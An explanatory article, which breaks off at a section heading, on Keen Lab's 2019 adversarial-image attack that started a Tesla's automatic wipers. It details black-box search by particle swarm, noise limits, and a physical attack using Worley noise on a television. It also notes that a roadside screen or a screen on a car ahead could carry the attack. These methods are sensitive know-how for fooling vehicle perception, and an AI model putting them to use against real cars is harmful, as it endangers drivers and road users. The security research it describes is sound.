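# Tencent Keen Security Lab's adversarial-image attack on Tesla's automatic windshield wipers

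## How the car decided from a camera image that it was raining

In March 2019, Keen Security Lab, a research group at the Chinese technology company Tencent, reported that it had started the automatic wipers of a Tesla Model S on a dry windshield by showing one of the car's cameras a computer-generated picture on a television. The car used a neural network to determine from camera images whether the windshield was wet, and the picture had the same effect on the wipers as water sprinkled on the glass. The car was a Model S 75 running software release 2018.6.1, with version 2.5 of the hardware for Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system.

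Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) contains the full account and also covers experiments with lane markings and with remote control of the steering. Keen Lab had published remote attacks on the Model S and Model X in 2016 and 2017. At the Black Hat security conference in 2018, it showed a remote break-in to the Autopilot computer, which processes the car's camera images (called APE, for "Autopilot ECU", in the report). Keen Lab wrote in a web summary of the 2019 work that Tesla fixed that weakness as soon as it heard of it. For the wiper research, Keen Lab used full administrative access to the Autopilot computer to take the software apart and watch it run. The attack with the television does not require such access to the target car.

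Tencent had also bought 5% of Tesla for $1.78 billion, according to Fortune's *The Chinese Maker of WeChat Is Now One of Tesla's Biggest Shareholders* (2017). Electrek's *Hackers show how Tesla Autopilot can be tricked* still called it a Tesla investor on the day the report came out. Relations seem to have been friendly enough, as Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, called the research "Solid work by Keen, as usual" in a tweet on 1 April 2019 (The Register, 2019).

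A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers train the network by running labelled examples through it and adjusting the weights a little at a time until the outputs match the labels. A classifier is a network that sorts its input into categories, usually by giving each category a score. An image classifier receives only a grid of pixel values. Training corrects its output for images like those in the training set, but there are vastly more possible grids than anyone could label, and nobody has checked the output for most of them.

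An adversarial example is an input deliberately built or altered to make a neural network give a wrong output. Keen Lab takes its illustration from a 2014 paper by Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy, in which an image classifier labels a photograph of a panda "panda" with 57.7% confidence. Adding a very small amount of carefully constructed noise leaves the picture looking exactly the same to a person, but the classifier now labels it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The wrong answer gets a much higher score than the right one did, so a program that relies only on high scores has no protection against this kind of error, and Tesla's wipers depended on such a score.

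### A camera in place of a rain sensor

Most automatic wipers use a small optical sensor behind the windshield rather than an image. The sensor measures light that the glass reflects back to it. Keen Lab explains that raindrops reduce this reflected light, and the sensor turns on the wipers when the light falls to a certain level.

The sensor relies on total internal reflection. A diode sends a beam, usually infrared, into the glass at roughly 45 degrees from the perpendicular. Where the outer surface of the glass meets air, light at any angle above about 41 degrees cannot get out, so the beam reflects back to a detector. Water's refractive index is closer to that of glass, so under a raindrop the limit rises to about 61 degrees and the beam escapes through the drop. Less light returns as the glass gets wetter. Because the sensor supplies its own light and tests a small patch of the windshield,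 the scenery outside has very little effect on the result.

Tesla had used this method itself. According to lunitiks, a member of the Tesla Motors Club forum, cars with the first generation of Autopilot had a dedicated rain sensor from the supplier Hella, which Tesla dropped from the second. The second-generation hardware arrived in October 2016 without working automatic wipers, which had been standard until then. Electrek (2017) reported that Musk said safety features had come first. On 27 December 2017, after about a year of delays, he promised the wipers "very soon".

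According to Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's director of AI, the company made the change to save money. He said in a 2018 talk that Tesla "famously tries to save money all over the place", and that Musk had reasoned that raindrops are visible and so "vision can do it". *Why Are Tesla's Automatic Wipers Such Garbage?* (Levin, 2024) quotes the talk. It also quotes an estimate by Chris Fox, an engineer at Munro & Associates, that the missing part would cost at most $10 per car and possibly less than a dollar. The car already had cameras for driving. Musk's tweet announcing the feature, reproduced in *Tesla Rain-Sensing Wipers Use Neural Net to Catch Raindrops* (Normile, 2018), described rain detection by neural net with no dedicated rain or sun sensors.

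Keen Lab dates the feature to software update 2017.50.3. Owners of the Model S and Model X began to receive it on 1 January 2018, with a "beta" label, according to Teslarati's *First look at Tesla’s complex automatic wipers for Autopilot 2 cars*. Drivers could choose between two sensitivity settings. Tesla's release notes, quoted by Electrek (2018), recommended Auto 1 for intermittent wiping once a medium amount of rain had collected, and Auto 2 for wiping at the first light mist or drizzle. The wiping speed then depended on how much rain built up between wipes. Teslarati reported that when one owner tested the system with a spray bottle, a little mist on the glass was enough to start the wipers.

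### One frame, from lens to wiper motor

The image comes from a fisheye camera with a 120-degree field of view, one of three forward-facing cameras on the car. The other two, "main" and "narrow", serve the driving functions. In the software that Keen Lab examined, the processing for the fisheye camera did little except run the wipers. *NN Changes in V9 (2018.39.7)*, a separate analysis on the Tesla Motors Club forum, likewise reports that in version 8 of Tesla's software, which the test car ran, normal Autopilot use seemed to involve the fisheye camera only for sensing rain.

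Each raw frame is 1,280 pixels wide and 960 high, with each pixel stored as a 16-bit integer. It is a high-dynamic-range image, which keeps detail in very bright and very dark areas at once. The neural networks cannot take it in that form, so the software removes a few rows at the edges and then applies tone mapping, which compresses the range of brightness to suit a network's input. The tone-mapping function produces several versions of the frame, including the range-compressed image and a layer of detected edges. A third version may come from a smoothing filter, judging by its name, but Keen Lab failed to get any results from it.

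Keen Lab was least sure about this early part of the chain. The researchers "think" the camera is a 12-bit model and "possibly" one with a red-clear-clear-blue colour filter. They assumed that the discarded rows carry only diagnostic and adjustment data because the datasheet for a similar sensor, which might not be the one Tesla used, describes such rows. They warn that their tone-mapped sample picture may be inaccurate. They were also working backwards from a compiled program whose main vision object alone took up more than 400 megabytes of memory, and they do not promise that their reconstruction matches Tesla's original design. Most of this uncertainty matters little for the wiper attack, because Keen Lab could judge an attack by replacing the image just before it entered the network and reading the number that came out.

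After preprocessing, the frame goes into a separate network for detecting rain. Keen Lab had been surprised to find that a single large perception network did most of Autopilot's visual work, but rain detection was an exception. Its network, which Keen Lab also calls the rain classifier, has its own definition file, "fisheye.prototxt". From the whole frame, the network computes a single number between 0 and 1, called the "rainy score", which represents the likelihood of moisture on the windshield. Nobody outside Tesla has shown that the score is an accurate probability, such that a score of 0.8 goes with rain in 80% of cases. To control the wipers, the score only has to be higher when the windshield is wet than when it is dry.

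The output can also be five numbers. Keen Lab found that the software converts between the two forms and that the later stages use the five-number form, but the lab did not study in detail how the values relate to one another. A natural guess is that they represent grades of rain, since the wipers have several speeds.

The software stores the result with the other detections for that camera. When all detections for the current cycle are complete, it calls a function named "autowiper_controller". This function uses the rain classifier's output, the driver's sensitivity setting and "other conditions" that Keen Lab does not list to produce a message containing the desired wiper speed. A separate program, "cantx", translates the message into the format of the CAN bus, the shared wiring over which a car's control units exchange short commands. The wiper unit receives the command and drives its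 motor.

Keen Lab chose the wipers as a way into Autopilot because this chain is so short. In its summary, the wiper software has to "check input, check threshold, and send output". The wipers involve no tracking or planning. Lane detection, which Keen Lab also attacks in the same report, feeds a running map of the surroundings and keeps a history of earlier lanes, and strict checks guard some of the map's parameters against false detections. Keen Lab describes the wiper feature as deciding purely from camera data, so no second instrument measures the water. If the rain score is wrong, the wipers will be wrong too, unless one of the unlisted conditions stops them.

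### Tunnels, smudges and labels

The rain score was sometimes wrong even without an attack. Karpathy described the problem in 2018, when he was giving a talk called "Building the Software 2.0 Stack". CleanTechnica's *Tesla Director Of AI Discusses Programming A Neural Net For Autopilot* reported on the talk from the TRAIN AI conference, while Karpathy's web page lists it under Spark-AI. He uses "Software 1.0" for code that people write and "Software 2.0" for code that an optimization process produces, typically by training a neural network. In Software 2.0, according to the abstract that Databricks published with a recording, developers spend much of their effort on "curating large, varied, and clean datasets" instead of designing an explicit algorithm. For the wipers, this means that Tesla's engineers collected pictures with and without rain and trained a neural network on them, instead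 of writing down what a raindrop looks like.

In remarks that Levin quotes and summarises, Karpathy said that the network at first made unanticipated errors, indicating rain in tunnels and when the windshield was smudged. Collins's notes on the talk, *Software 2.0 by Andrej Karpathy*, also record wipers starting in tunnels.

Wiping for a smudge is a different mistake from wiping for a tunnel, because a smudge is on the glass and blurs the view somewhat as water does, while a tunnel is part of the scene beyond it. In the tunnel, either the change of light brought out old dirt on the windshield, or the network was responding to the look of the tunnel itself. The tunnel's appearance would cause an optical sensor little trouble, because the scene has almost no effect on what it measures. A classifier that works on the whole picture has to learn from examples which features belong to the windshield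 and which to the world outside, and in its early months Tesla's had not learned this reliably. In Keen Lab's own experiments, too, the camera method seemed less reliable than the traditional one in some scenarios.

Tesla's remedy was to have staff label a very large number of further examples of what was rain and what was not, work that Levin calls painstaking. According to Collins's notes, the hard part is choosing which images to label, because Tesla's cars can supply practically unlimited footage but Tesla has to pay people to label it. The most useful images are those on which the network fails, and finding them means noticing odd behaviour such as wipers running in a tunnel. Labellers also need a way to pass on images they can't interpret, so that these can be settled later. CleanTechnica's report gives the related example of yellow traffic lights, which appear far less often than red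 or green ones but which the network has to handle equally well.

This procedure deals with mistakes that ordinary driving reveals. Thousands of cars pass through tunnels every day, so a fault there soon shows up in the data. An image computed to raise the rain score will not appear in the footage until someone puts one in front of a car. There is no particular reason to expect that labelling tunnels and smudges will produce a correct output for such an image.

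Karpathy said in 2018 that the wiper system "mostly works". Tesla later replaced the network, and Electrek reported that a version released with software 2019.40.1.1 had been trained on more than a million images. Keen Lab's car ran a much earlier release, 2018.6.1. If the release numbers stand for year and week, as they appear to, that release came about eight weeks after the first public version of the feature.

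## How Keen Lab found image noise that the network read as rain

Keen Lab used its own test car to search for an image that would raise the rain score on a dry windshield. With access to the Autopilot computer, the researchers could replace the camera's image with their own just before the rain classifier processed it, then read the resulting score. This is a digital attack because the false image exists only as data inside the computer, whereas a physical attack changes only what the camera sees.

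Tencent Keen Security Lab counted a substituted image as a success if its rain score reached a threshold, such as 0.25. The report does not specify whether Tesla's software starts the wipers at that value, and there may be no single value, since the wiper controller also uses the driver's sensitivity setting. The score mattered more to the search than the threshold because it showed small improvements. Images that score 0.02 and 0.05 both leave the wipers still, so someone who could only watch the wipers couldn't tell them apart, but the second is slightly closer to the goal and a search can build on it.

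### Why the researchers had no gradient

Attackers usually build an adversarial example by following the gradient, a list with one number per pixel showing how fast the score would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. If the attacker knows every weight and operation in the network, a computer can get the whole list in one pass by working backwards through the layers. Engineers also use this procedure, called backpropagation, to train networks. The attacker then changes each pixel a little in the direction that raises the score. Goodfellow and colleagues made the noise for their panda this way.

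Keen Lab found two obstacles to using backpropagation on the rain classifier. First, Tesla had converted the network's calculations from 32-bit floating-point numbers to 8-bit integers to make it run faster. An 8-bit integer can take only 256 values, so the network has to round, and rounding can erase a slight change in the input. The slope of a rounding function is zero almost everywhere, and backpropagation needs nonzero slopes. Second, some of the layers were Tesla's own designs and existed only as compiled code for the graphics processor. The researchers could run this code but did not have the formulas behind it. They therefore treated the whole network as a black box, using its inputs and outputs without knowing its weights or gradients.

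Keen Lab had the network's definition file and the compiled program, so it could probably have rebuilt the missing layers in ordinary arithmetic, given enough time. It looked instead for a method that needed only the network's score, because that was quicker.

### The price of a query

The first methods they tried were existing black-box attacks, including zeroth-order optimization, or ZOO. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, estimate the gradient by trial. They make one pixel slightly brighter and read the output, then make it slightly darker and read the output again. The slope for pixel *i* is approximately

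[f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

where f is the quantity the attacker wants to change, x is the image, h is a small step, and eᵢ is an image that is 1 at pixel *i* and 0 everywhere else. Each pixel costs two queries, a query being one image sent to the network and one answer read back.

In Keen Lab's set-up, each query meant uploading an image to the car and waiting for the result, which took at least one second. A frame of 1,280 by 960 pixels, for example, has 1,228,800 values, so a full gradient would take 2,457,600 queries, two for each value. That would take about 28 days at one second per query and would be enough for only one step, while attacks of this kind often need hundreds.

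ZOO uses several shortcuts to avoid this. It estimates slopes for only 128 randomly chosen values at a time and updates those before choosing more. It can also search for a coarse noise image, 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, and enlarge it to the size of the photograph. When the coarse grid is not enough, ZOO moves to finer ones and uses more of its queries on the regions that have changed most. With the coarse grid alone and a limit of 1,500 steps, Chen and colleagues fooled Inception-v3, a large image classifier, on 88.9% of 150 test photographs. Each attack took about 20 minutes.

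Chen and colleagues, however, could query Inception-v3 on their own graphics card. At 128 slopes per step and two queries per slope, 1,500 steps require 384,000 queries, which would have taken Keen Lab nearly four and a half days at one query per second. For a harder test, Chen and colleagues made the classifier label a picture of a bagel "grand piano". This took 20,000 steps and about 260 minutes. At one query per second, it would have taken 59 days.

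Keen Lab also tried larger steps, but the results were not good enough. The 8-bit arithmetic may have contributed, although the report does not discuss this. ZOO's test changes are tiny (h is 0.0001 in all the published experiments), and after rounding, such a small change might not alter the rain score.

The other approach was to train a substitute model, the attacker's own network that imitates the target. The attacker knows everything about the substitute and can compute its gradients directly. Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an image made to fool one network also fools another that does the same job. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) label a small set of images using the target and train a first rough copy on them. They use the copy to find the changes to each image that would affect its output most, make those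 changes, and label the new images using the target. Each round doubles the collection, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds.

At one second each, 6,400 queries take less than two hours, so the delay alone does not explain why this method failed on the Tesla. But those queries used images of handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels, and a frame from the car's camera has more than 1,500 times as many pixels. For small colour pictures of road signs, Papernot and colleagues began with as many as 1,000 images. The same repeated doubling turns 1,000 images into 64,000, which would take almost 18 hours to query. Chen and colleagues thought it impractical to train a substitute for a network as large as Inception-v3, because the substitute would need a similar capacity and a lot of training data.

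An attack computed on a copy can also work less well on the target. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, Chen and colleagues found that a strong attack computed on a copy fooled the target in 25.3% of cases, while ZOO succeeded every time. Keen Lab says only that training a copy is computationally complex and that the slow connection ruled out any method that converges slowly. It does not say how many queries it made before giving up.

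### Fifty noise images and a shared best

The researchers then turned to particle swarm optimization, which uses no gradients. Kennedy and Eberhart introduced it in *Particle Swarm Optimization* (1995) as a way to optimize nonlinear functions, based on simulations of social behaviour such as birds flocking in search of food. Each particle is a candidate solution, which for Keen Lab was a complete noise image, with one number to add to each pixel of the original frame. As the particles move through the space of possible noise images, the algorithm records the best position each particle has visited and the best position found by any of them.

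In the standard version, which Mosli, Wright and colleagues (2019), in *They Might Not Be Giants*, set out for attacks on image classifiers, two formulas govern each move:

vᵢ(t+1) = w·vᵢ(t) + c₁·r₁·[g − xᵢ(t)] + c₂·r₂·[pᵢ − xᵢ(t)]

xᵢ(t+1) = xᵢ(t) + vᵢ(t+1)

Here xᵢ(t) is the position of particle *i* in round *t*, meaning all its noise values, and vᵢ(t) is its velocity, the amount by which those values change in a round. g is the swarm's best position so far, and pᵢ is the particle's own best. The inertia weight w determines how much of the old velocity carries over. The constants c₁ and c₂ set the strength of the pull toward the two best positions, and r₁ and r₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1 that the program redraws each round.

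As an invented example, suppose a particle's noise value at one pixel is 200 and its velocity there is 40. The value at that pixel was 260 in the particle's own best image and 500 in the swarm's best image, so the gaps are 60 and 300. If w is 0.7, c₁ and c₂ are both 1.5, r₁ is 0.4 and r₂ is 0.6, the new velocity is 0.7 × 40 + 1.5 × 0.4 × 300 + 1.5 × 0.6 × 60 = 28 + 180 + 54 = 262. Adding this to the noise value moves it from 200 to 462, most of the way to the swarm's best.

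The program does this for every pixel, adds the new noise to the original frame, and sends the result to the network. If the rain score is higher than the particle's previous best, the new position becomes pᵢ. If it is the highest score so far for any particle, the position also becomes g, and the next round's update pulls every particle toward it. Each particle needs one query per round regardless of the number of pixels, whereas a full gradient takes more queries as the number of pixels grows.

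Keen Lab started with 50 particles, each a random noise image of the same shape as the frame, with every value below 1,000 in a 16-bit integer format. A signed 16-bit integer can go up to 32,767, so the limit was about 3% of the maximum, though how strong such noise looks depends on the frame's brightness. The Autopilot computer scored each particle, and then the swarm moved. After "several iterations", the best score had risen from very low to high and stayed there.

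The report does not give w, c₁, c₂, the number of rounds, or whether the limit of 1,000 still applied once the particles began to move, so the search is hard to repeat exactly and its duration is unknown. One round of 50 particles took at least 50 seconds, so ten rounds would have taken more than eight minutes and a hundred at least an hour and 23 minutes.

A particle swarm of 50 candidates can find useful noise among more than a million pixel values because the attacker does not need the best solution, which a swarm is not guaranteed to find. Any noise image that lifts the score over the threshold is enough, and there are probably a great many of them.

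Mosli and colleagues published figures that support this about six months after Keen Lab's report. With 20 particles, their swarm fooled Inception-v3 on 82.0% of test photographs and needed 2,833 queries on average, which would take about 47 minutes at Keen Lab's speed. On CIFAR-10, a swarm of 10 particles succeeded 63% of the time with an average of 215 queries, and a swarm of 50 succeeded 90% of the time with an average of 912. These numbers give only a rough idea of how many queries Keen Lab's search may have needed, because the networks were different and Mosli and colleagues had modified the algorithm. In their version, the velocity determines only the direction in which a value moves, and a separate setting determines how far.

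They report that ZOO needed about 450 times as many queries as the swarm on the large photographs. This assumes 1,280,000 queries for ZOO, but the step limit that Chen and colleagues report implies 384,000, which would make the ratio about 135. The swarm also altered the photographs roughly three times as much as ZOO did, by the usual measure of distance between two images. For a target that is slow to query, such as a car, the reduction in queries is still well worth the larger alterations. Researchers working on Tesla's lane detection later compared five search methods of this general kind and found that particle swarm optimization worked best.

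### From 0.0113 to 0.8204

Keen Lab published one result in detail. The original frame had a rain score of 0.0113, indicating a dry windshield. Adding the noise from a single run of the search raised the score to 0.8204, more than three times the example threshold. The researchers could hardly tell the two pictures apart. When they loaded the altered image into the Autopilot computer with the automatic wipers switched on, the wipers "started working very fast". The false score was therefore enough to make the wiper controller run the wipers, whatever other conditions it checks, at least in the state the car was in that day.

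This single example does not establish a success rate, because Keen Lab does not say how many frames it tried or whether any runs failed. It also does not report whether the same noise would work on a second frame, which matters because the view from a moving car changes constantly. The scores of the first 50 random images would help explain the result. If random noise of the same strength raised the score to about 0.2, the network had a general weakness for grainy pictures, and the search only increased the effect. If all 50 scored close to 0.01, the effect depended on the particular pattern that the swarm found. The description of the starting score as "very low" makes the second explanation more likely, but it is too imprecise to confirm it.

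### Earlier attacks on commercial systems

Keen Lab distinguishes its work from most earlier research, which it says attacked models that the researchers had trained themselves. The rain classifier was "an actual commercial model" that Tesla had tested and put on the market. Several teams had attacked commercial systems before 2019, but their targets differed in ways that partly support Keen Lab's distinction.

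Papernot and colleagues attacked a network hosted by MetaMind, an online machine-learning service, and it misclassified 84.24% of their adversarial examples. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016), which Keen Lab cites for the substitute method, reports similar attacks on services run by Amazon and Google, with misclassification rates of 96.19% and 88.94% after 800 queries to each. These attackers used only the labels that the services returned, although Amazon's also offered confidence values. Keen Lab had more information, because it could read a score to four decimal places. But all three services trained their models on data that customers uploaded, and the researchers had uploaded the training data themselves, a set of handwritten digits. They therefore chose the model's task, though they did not know what kind of model the service had built.

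Researchers had also used a particle swarm in 2016 to attack Face++, a commercial face-recognition service that returned its three most likely names for a photograph, with confidence scores. They changed only a pair of glasses drawn onto the face, and tried to make the service mistake one person for another. With 25 particles, the attack succeeded in all three runs for each of the four pairs of people they tried, and the average number of queries per pair ranged from 25 to 134. Keen Lab could have made 134 queries in a little over two minutes. But here too, the researchers had trained the service themselves, on pictures of ten people, and they did not make real glasses for this test.

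Other targets match Keen Lab's description better. Chen and colleagues mention a successful 2016 attack on Clarifai.com, an image-classification service whose workings the attackers could not see. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) describes an attack on Google Cloud Vision and distinguishes it from the Google service targeted in the earlier substitute attacks. Google had trained Cloud Vision on large amounts of its own data and sold it ready to use, while the earlier service learned from the user's data. By April 2018, researchers had therefore fooled a finished commercial model without knowing anything about its training.

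Keen Lab's "most" is therefore fair, but earlier attacks had already targeted commercial systems, and at least one had used a particle swarm. Those attacks made online models return wrong labels, while Keen Lab fooled a model inside a car that people could buy and made its wiper motor run.

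## How a picture on a television started the wipers

The noise that raised the rain score to 0.8204 existed only inside the Autopilot computer, and Keen Lab had no way to reproduce it physically. It changed each pixel of the frame by a separate small amount. To get the same frame from the real camera, an attacker would have to adjust the brightness of everything in a 120-degree view, including the sky, road and buildings, to match a pattern of more than a million values. The camera might not register changes that small.

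Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, faced the same difficulties when they attacked road signs, but they could restrict the problem to the sign. An attacker cannot control the background, so they used a mask, a grid of zeros and ones, to keep every computed change on the sign's surface. They tested each candidate pattern against photographs of the sign from many distances and angles, and penalized colours a printer could not reproduce. This produced a set of black and white stickers for a stop sign. The stickers made a classifier give the chosen wrong label for every image in the laboratory and for 84.8% of the video frames in a test from a moving car. The classifier worked on cropped pictures of signs, so the part the attackers could change made up most of its input.

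Rain has no such boundary because drops can land anywhere on the windshield, so the rain classifier uses the whole frame. Keen Lab gives this as the main difference between its task and attacks on signs or faces, but that slightly overstates the contrast. *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* (2019) describes a patch that makes YOLOv3, a network for locating objects, miss virtually everything in an image, including objects far from the patch. A change in one part of the view can therefore affect a network's output for the rest, and the wiper attack came to depend on this too.

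### Confining the noise to a patch

Keen Lab next restricted the noise to a patch, a bounded area that carries the whole adversarial pattern. It took the form from Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, who had made a sticker that causes image classifiers to report a toaster. Their program pastes the patch into many photographs at random positions, sizes and angles, and looks for the patch p that gives the highest average score:

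p̂ = arg maxₚ E[log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t))]

Here ŷ is the label the attacker wants, and A is the operation that applies t, a rotation or change of size, to patch p and pastes it into photograph x at location l. E is the average over random choices of x, t and l. Averaging over photographs makes the patch work against backgrounds the attacker has never seen. When Brown and colleagues put a printed patch on a table next to a banana, the classifier's output changed from "banana" with 97% confidence to "toaster" with 99%.

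On the Tesla, noise confined to a patch gave a lower rain score than noise over the whole frame, but the score stayed above the threshold. Keen Lab does not give its exact value. This attack was still digital, and the researchers found the patch hard to reproduce physically because they could not easily control its shape and brightness. They also tried using a mathematical penalty to reduce the number of points that had to change, but the results were disappointing.

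Brightness is a problem because the search had produced pixel values for the network's input. If someone prints those values on paper, daylight, the lens, exposure and tone mapping all alter them before they reach the network. Other researchers' attacks have failed completely at this stage. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) reports that a printed patch four feet square on the roof of a Jeep had no apparent effect on a network processing drone video.

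### Searching through the car's own camera

Keen Lab searched for an adversarial picture in the physical world rather than converting a finished digital pattern into a physical one, a method it called "end to end adversarial example generation". A program generates a picture, and an electronic display shows it in front of the car. The fisheye camera captures the scene, the Autopilot computer processes the frame as usual, and the researchers read the rain score. An optimization algorithm then uses the score to change the picture, and the cycle repeats.

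This method does not require calculating how the lens and tone mapping will change the picture, because the score is measured after both have acted on it. A pattern that the camera cannot record scores badly. Keen Lab does not name the algorithm it used at this stage, but a particle swarm would have been suitable because it needs only scores.

A display can also show a new picture immediately, without the time and paper needed to print one. Keen Lab thought displays were more practical for a real attack and suggested placing one at the roadside or on the back of the car in front. Taxis in China often carry advertising screens in the rear window.

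The display is at a disadvantage because the fisheye lens, as Keen Lab notes, greatly reduces its share of the image. A rough calculation can estimate that share, using invented distances and assuming that the lens spreads its 120 degrees evenly over the 1,280 columns. A television 1.2 metres wide, three metres from the camera, would span about 23 degrees and cover 241 columns and 137 rows, or 2.7% of the frame. At one metre it would cover about 21%. The attacker has to raise the score for the whole frame using only this area, while the rest of the picture still shows a dry windshield.

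### Salt-and-pepper noise and Worley noise

The researchers first generated pictures of salt-and-pepper noise, which consists of isolated white and black pixels, and tried it in both grey and colour. The rain score hardly rose. Keen Lab guessed that the camera's resolution was too low to capture the details.

The guess is plausible. In the three-metre example, one camera pixel would cover about eight pixels of a high-definition screen in each direction, or about 64 in all. The black and white dots in that area would mostly average out to a nearly uniform grey.

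Worley noise, which Keen Lab tried next, has much larger features. Computer-graphics programs use it to make textures that nobody has to draw by hand. Yan, Deng and colleagues (2021), in *On Procedural Adversarial Noise Attack And Defense*, set out the procedure. A program scatters points at random over the image, then gives each pixel a value according to its distance from the nearest point:

F(x, y) = minᵢ √[(x − xᵢ)² + (y − yᵢ)²]

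If two neighbouring points lie at (100, 100) and (160, 100), the pixel at (110, 100) is 10 from the nearest point, so its value is 10. The value rises to 30 at (130, 100), halfway between the points, and then falls again. Across the whole image, these values form a mosaic of cells that shade smoothly from centre to border and can look like stone, water or living tissue. In the three-metre example, a cell 100 screen pixels wide would still be about 12 camera pixels wide, so the camera would record it easily.

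With Worley noise the attack worked, and the picture that Keen Lab played on the television started the wipers.

Resolution may not be the whole reason for the difference. Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González (2018), in *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, compared patterned and random noise without a camera, by adding both directly to 5,000 digital photographs. They limited each change to 16 steps on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. The classifier Inception-v3 mislabelled 22.3% of the photographs before any noise was added, 27.0% with a typical random noise image, and 57.7% with a typical image of Perlin noise, another computer-graphics texture. Their random noise was not salt-and-pepper noise, but the result suggests that scattered dots might have failed on the Tesla even with a sharper camera.

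Yan and colleagues later tested Worley noise in this way, with changes of at most about 12 steps. Using 100 scattered points, they got error rates between 41.8% and 63.4% on four large image classifiers. Their faint patterns covered whole photographs, and any wrong label counted as a success, whereas Keen Lab showed a plainly visible pattern in one part of the view and needed one particular error.

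Soft, coarse patterns can also fool a network through a real lens. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes an attack that uses a dotted sticker on the camera, and in *AdvRain*, Guesmi, Hanif and Shafique (2023) designed such stickers to imitate raindrops. The optics blur the drops into spots. Twenty drops reduced one standard classifier's average accuracy by more than 45%. Real drops on a windshield are also very close to the camera and probably appear blurred in its images, which may partly explain why smoothly shaded cells worked on the rain classifier.

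### Whether the network responded to texture

Keen Lab offered a different explanation, that Worley noise worked "perhaps because the neural network mainly concerns about the texture" of its input. Four months earlier, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues had published evidence of this tendency in image classifiers in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018). They combined the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with elephant skin, and had people and networks classify the images. When people named one of the two objects, their answers matched the shape 95.9% of the time. The answers from ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, matched the texture 77.9% of the time.

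This preference came largely from the training data. Geirhos and colleagues trained the same kind of network on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, which made texture useless as a clue, and the network then classified images by shape in 81% of cases. The rain classifier was trained on different data, so its preferences could also differ.

Relying on texture to detect rain would hardly be a bias, though. Geirhos and colleagues count any region as texture if its statistics stay the same from place to place, so a picture full of bottles is a texture, while a single bottle is an object. By that standard, a windshield covered in drops is a texture. A network that has to detect drops of any shape in any position could reasonably learn to respond to that texture.

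Co and colleagues wrote that texture bias "does not fully explain" why such small changes alter the output so drastically. When they checked whether noise patterns pushed photographs toward labels with a similar texture, they found that only a few did, such as Perlin noise, which often led to "brain coral". They suspected that the patterns disturb the simple features, such as edges and blobs, that a network computes in its first layers. Their doubt about texture applies less strongly to the television picture, which was not a small change and may have resembled what the network had learned to detect.

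In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) question the texture bias itself. They point out that the pictures in the earlier experiment had texture across the background as well as on the object, which favoured texture in the networks' answers, while people had answered by clicking on icons that showed outlines. They instead removed one kind of information at a time. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away fine texture, but only 28% when they cut each picture into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces. They conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape, meaning the form of small parts. Networks for satellite and aerial images relied more on texture, so how much a network uses texture varies with the task.

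The cells in Worley noise have rounded outlines and repeat across the image, so the success of the television picture cannot show which of these two features affected the rain classifier. Keen Lab had access to the Autopilot computer and could have investigated this by smoothing or shuffling a frame of a wet windshield and reading the new score, but it reports no such test.

### Access to build the picture and access to show it

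The researchers had to read a car's rain score while searching for the picture, but showing the finished picture takes only a screen in view of the camera. An attacker could therefore develop the picture on one car and then use it against another without touching the second car.

This assumes that the picture works on other cars, and Keen Lab does not report trying it on any. Cars with the same software release probably run the same network, which would make this more likely. Patterned noise can also fool several different networks. One Perlin image that Co and colleagues tested caused error rates of 86.7%, 77.4% and 73.2% on three classifiers. But the search had fitted the picture to one camera, one windshield and one screen position, and a software update could replace the network.

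Someone without access to an Autopilot computer might also try random Worley pictures on a parked Tesla and watch the wipers. The search could be short. Co and colleagues used a version of Perlin noise with only four settings, and their attacks succeeded after fewer than ten queries on average. However, they counted any wrong label as a success, and Keen Lab does not say how many Worley pictures failed before one worked.

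### What the published test leaves out

Keen Lab gives scores from before and after the digital attack, but none for the television test. It also doesn't report how many times it ran the television test, how often the wipers started, the size of the screen, its distance from the car or the lighting. According to Tesla's statement, quoted by Electrek, the television was directly in front of the windshield. Distance matters because, in the calculation above, moving the screen from one metre to three reduces its share of the frame by a factor of eight. Brown and colleagues found that their toaster patch had some effect on a commercial recognition app, but only when it filled a large part of the image.

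Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) at the car-electronics company Harman documented a similar set-up much more fully in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*. They showed altered speed-limit signs on a television 7 to 15 metres from a camera, at angles of up to 45 degrees. At each position they also photographed the unaltered sign, and they counted a success only where the classifier read the unaltered one correctly. Otherwise they might have credited the attack with errors the classifier would have made anyway.

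The wiper test especially needed a comparison with an ordinary picture on the same television, because Tesla's network already gave false alarms in tunnels and for smudges. A bright screen close to the car changes the light on the glass and can make dirt or reflections more visible. If a football match had also started the wipers, the Worley picture would have been just another false alarm. The salt-and-pepper pictures are a partial control. They went through the same procedure and barely raised the score, so a lit screen was probably not enough by itself, although the two kinds of picture may have differed in overall brightness.

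Testing a photograph of raindrops and a Worley picture straight from the generator would show whether the search had achieved anything. Brown and colleagues made a similar comparison between their patch and an ordinary picture of a toaster. The ordinary picture did much worse, so the optimization had produced something more effective than a picture of the real object. Keen Lab publishes no score for either the raindrop photograph or the unoptimized Worley picture, so it is impossible to tell whether the attack needed an optimized pattern or whether almost any watery picture would have worked.

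### An adversarial example or a picture of water

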